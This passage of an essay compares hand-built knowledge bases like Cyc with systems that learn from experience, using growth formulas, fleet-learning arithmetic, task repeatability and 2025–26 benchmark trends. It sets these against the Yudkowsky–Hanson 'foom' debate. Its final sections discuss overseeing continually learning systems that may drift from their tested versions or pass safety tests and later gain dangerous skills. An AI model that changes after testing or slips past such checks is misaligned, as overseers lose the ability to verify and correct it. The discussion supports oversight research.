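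The disagreement depends on whether a half-finished version would be useful. The brain evolved in small steps, most of which must have helped the animals that had them, which is a reason to expect useful partial versions. Byrnes replies that a partial version wouldn't attract much attention unless it could do something language models can't, and that by then it would be nearly complete. Today's streaming agents are consistent with his view, because they learn from scratch but can't compete with language models at general work. But they don't settle the disagreement, because the same would be true if their approach were going to fail.

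### Two growth formulas

The number of facts in a hand-built store grows with labour:

$$K = K_0 + r\,p\,t$$

where $K_0$ is the number of facts at the start, $r$ is how many facts one person adds in a year, $p$ is the number of people, and $t$ is time in years. At Cyc's average of about 15,000 assertions per person-year, 100 people would add 1.5 million a year. They would add no more in the tenth year than in the first, and doubling the output would mean hiring and training another 100 people.

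Lenat hoped to escape from this straight line. If Cyc had learned to read, its growth would have had a second term that depended on what it already knew:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = r\,p + g\,K$$

If $g$ were 0.5 a year, then once the store held 3 million assertions, reading would add as many each year as the 100 people did. From then on, growth would be close to exponential. This is Yudkowsky's feedback loop in a knowledge base. Cyc's record suggests that $g$ stayed close to zero for forty years.

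For a learned system, error often falls along a power law like the one Generalist reported for its robot model, and the amount of data depends on how many copies of the system collect it:

$$L = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad D = n\,s\,t$$

Here $L$ is the error, $D$ is the amount of experience, $n$ is the number of copies, $s$ is their speed compared with real time, and $t$ is how long they run. $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants, as before. A company can increase $n$ by buying more machines and copying the program onto them, which is much easier than finding more knowledge engineers.

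But the power law also slows progress. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, doubling the amount of experience reduces the error by about 7%. A fleet of fixed size that reduced its error by 7% in its second year would need two more years for the next 7%, and then another four. Steady improvement therefore requires a fleet that keeps growing, which costs more and more money.

Capability can still jump suddenly under a power law if someone finds a better method. If $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, a thousandfold increase in experience would cut the error to a quarter instead of a half, and a rival using the old method would need a millionfold increase to match that. Yudkowsky and Byrnes have this kind of advantage in mind, though the formula doesn't imply that such a method exists or that only one group would have it.

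Long tasks can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose a job has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps finishes about 13% of the time. At 0.5% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 0.1% it finishes 82% of the time. A buyer may see a useless product become useful even though its error rate has been falling steadily for years.

### A thousand robots for one day

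Large fleets can collect experience at a remarkable rate. By LeCun's estimate a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. A thousand robots that are active 16 hours a day record that much in a single day:

$$1{,}000 \text{ robots} \times 16 \text{ hours} = 16{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

These hours differ from a childhood because the robots record them in parallel, so the hours don't build on one another. Suppose all the robots start with the same network, which can't yet grasp anything. On the first day they record 16,000 hours of clumsy attempts at grasping, and none practises pouring from a jug because none can hold one. A child spends most of those four years using skills learned earlier to learn harder ones.

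The company could pool the recordings overnight, train the network on them and give every robot the improved version by morning. By the second evening the fleet would have 32,000 hours of experience, but it would have had only one chance to build on what it had already learned. If laying a table takes twenty stages of skill, each dependent on the one before, the fleet needs at least twenty rounds of practice and retraining, however many robots it has. Adding robots helps only until each stage takes a single day.

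Faster updates would help, and a fleet of robots has some advantages over a child. A thousand robots in a thousand homes would meet many more kinds of cup and cupboard, and what one robot learned from an accident could reach all the others by morning. Byrnes lists this merging of what different copies have learned among the reasons AI could exceed people. He expects training from a random start to adult level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, with faster hardware, parallel experience and avoiding human inefficiencies making it more than 100 times faster. A speed-up of exactly 100 times would reduce twenty years to about ten weeks, so two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500 times.

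A program can read or write code hundreds of times faster than a person, but a robot has to wait as long as a person does for water to boil, so $s$ is close to 1 for physical practice. A two-week education would therefore have to come mostly from text, software and simulation, unless the system needed much less physical experience than a child gets.

### Practice that can and can't be repeated

Real practice also wears machines out. If each robot needed a repair every 1,000 hours, for example, the fleet would need 16 repairs a day. A robot learning by trial and error in a kitchen can start a fire, so its owners have to prevent some of the mistakes it would learn most from.

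Many valuable jobs have a different problem, which Dwarkesh Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asks why AI systems have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at writing software, even though a program can easily check whether the right item is in a shopping basket or whether code passes its tests. This is partly because training data with pictures are scarcer than code and video takes up a lot of a model's input, but Patel thinks a further reason has received too little attention.

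A task also has to be what he calls "grindable", meaning that many copies of the system can attempt it at once from exactly the same starting point. For example, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and ask each to add the same feature. Buying something on Amazon is not grindable in this way, because Amazon would detect and block the agents. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but that has taken a lot of human labour.

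| Task | How soon the result is known | Can a thousand copies repeat it from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | Minutes | Yes |
| Adding a feature to software | Minutes or hours | Yes |
| Ordering from a website | Minutes | Only on an imitation of the site |
| Folding a shirt | Minutes | Only roughly, and somebody has to reset the shirt |
| Winning a court case | Months or years | No |
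| Building a company | Years | No |

Even after a company succeeds, its founder can't rerun its history with one decision changed to see which one mattered. Models currently learn little from each attempt, so training them takes a great many attempts, which isn't possible for the tasks at the bottom of the table.

Patel expects that training models to use websites will soon become much easier, because models that are good at coding will be able to build accurate imitations of the sites. The AI companies also hope that practice on enough repeatable tasks will teach a model to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information, and that these abilities will carry over to politics or business. Patel calls this an open empirical question. If the companies are right, models will need repeatable tasks only during training. Otherwise, capability will grow quickly in software and mathematics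 and much more slowly in jobs that happen once.

Patel's argument also applies to foom, since part of AI research is repeatable. A system can try thousands of small changes to a training program and measure each result. But a full-scale training run is expensive and slow, so the feedback loop Yudkowsky described would probably be fast for some research problems and slow for others.

### What the trends of 2025 and 2026 measure

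METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In January 2026 it estimated this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic models released nine months apart in 2025. The length doubled about every four months, even allowing for a later correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months of 2026.

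Both trends are much steeper than anything in Cyc's history, but they come from language models, which combine several sources of ability. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that most of their ability still comes from imitating human text rather than from reinforcement learning (RL). According to one reader's summary, the main reason is that a model learns something from every token it imitates but very little from each attempt at a task. The reader also suggests that imitation supplies the ways of reasoning, and practice teaches the model when to use each of them.

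Others have objected that practice can sometimes create new abilities, and expect it to matter more in the models of 2026 and 2027. More human text alone can't easily explain the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, since the games were new and came without instructions. But companies don't publish enough about their training to separate the effects of practice from those of human text, and better scaffolds account for part of the improvement in many scores.

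These trends therefore give little information about either route in its pure form. No measured system got its ability from millions of hand-entered rules or from years of its own sensory experience. The tests also favour tasks that a program can score and repeat, which suit current training best, so METR's doubling time is not a sound basis for predicting how quickly a kitchen robot will improve.

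So far, growth looks more like Hanson's fast-growing industry than Yudkowsky's single winner. By November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models at or near a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, apparently with the more helpful scaffold instead of the standard one. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far apart the leaders are, and the test might not reflect a lead in AI research at all. Byrnes would add that language models are the wrong place to look, since he expects the jump to come from a different kind of system.

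### Checking a system that keeps changing

The two routes also require different kinds of oversight. An assertion in a knowledge base stays the same until someone edits it, and a person can read it, find out who entered it and correct it. A system that learns during use may behave differently from the version that passed its safety tests, even if nobody has intentionally changed it.

Byrnes warns that such a system may fail at a dangerous task during a test because it doesn't yet understand something, then work it out a month later. A test of present skill would miss this, so testers would have to give the system time, materials and a chance to practise, and measure how far it gets. Byrnes wants researchers to develop procedures for testing such systems in isolation before the systems look important, because he expects little time afterwards.

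Overseers could also limit how much a system changes between tests. Physical Intelligence's robots already learn in rounds, and each new version could be tested before anyone uses it. For a system that learns continuously, the operator could save a copy at regular intervals, repeat the tests on each copy and return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. The intervals should be measured in hours of experience instead of calendar time. Under a rule requiring a new test after every 1,000 hours of experience, operators would test a single robot about every two months and the fleet of a thousand robots 16 times a day.

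This kind of testing has drawbacks that may make it unworkable. Saved copies are useful only if the operator notices the problem, and returning to an old copy loses everything useful the system has learned since. A company whose rival updates every hour would be under pressure to test less. Hanson suggested in 2008 that developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems did. An insurer would then have its own reasons to test. That might work for a delivery robot, but no insurer could cover the disasters that Yudkowsky and Byrnes fear.

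Defenders of learning can reply that a large knowledge base is also unpredictable. Someone can read each of Cyc's 30 million assertions without knowing what they imply together. They form about 450 trillion pairs, and checking one pair a second would take about 14 million years. One new rule in a general context can change the answers to questions that its author never considered. A language model with fixed weights is similarly unpredictable if its scaffold keeps adding notes, although people can at least read the notes.

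This reply shows that reading every item is no substitute for testing the whole system, but a knowledge base is still easier to oversee than a learned network. If a knowledge base gives a bad answer, its operators can usually trace the argument, correct the faulty assertion and ask the same question again. They can also stop adding facts while they investigate. If a network that has learned from months of experience fails, its operators may be able to reproduce the failure from a saved copy but not find out which experience caused it, and more training to correct the failure may change other behaviour as well.
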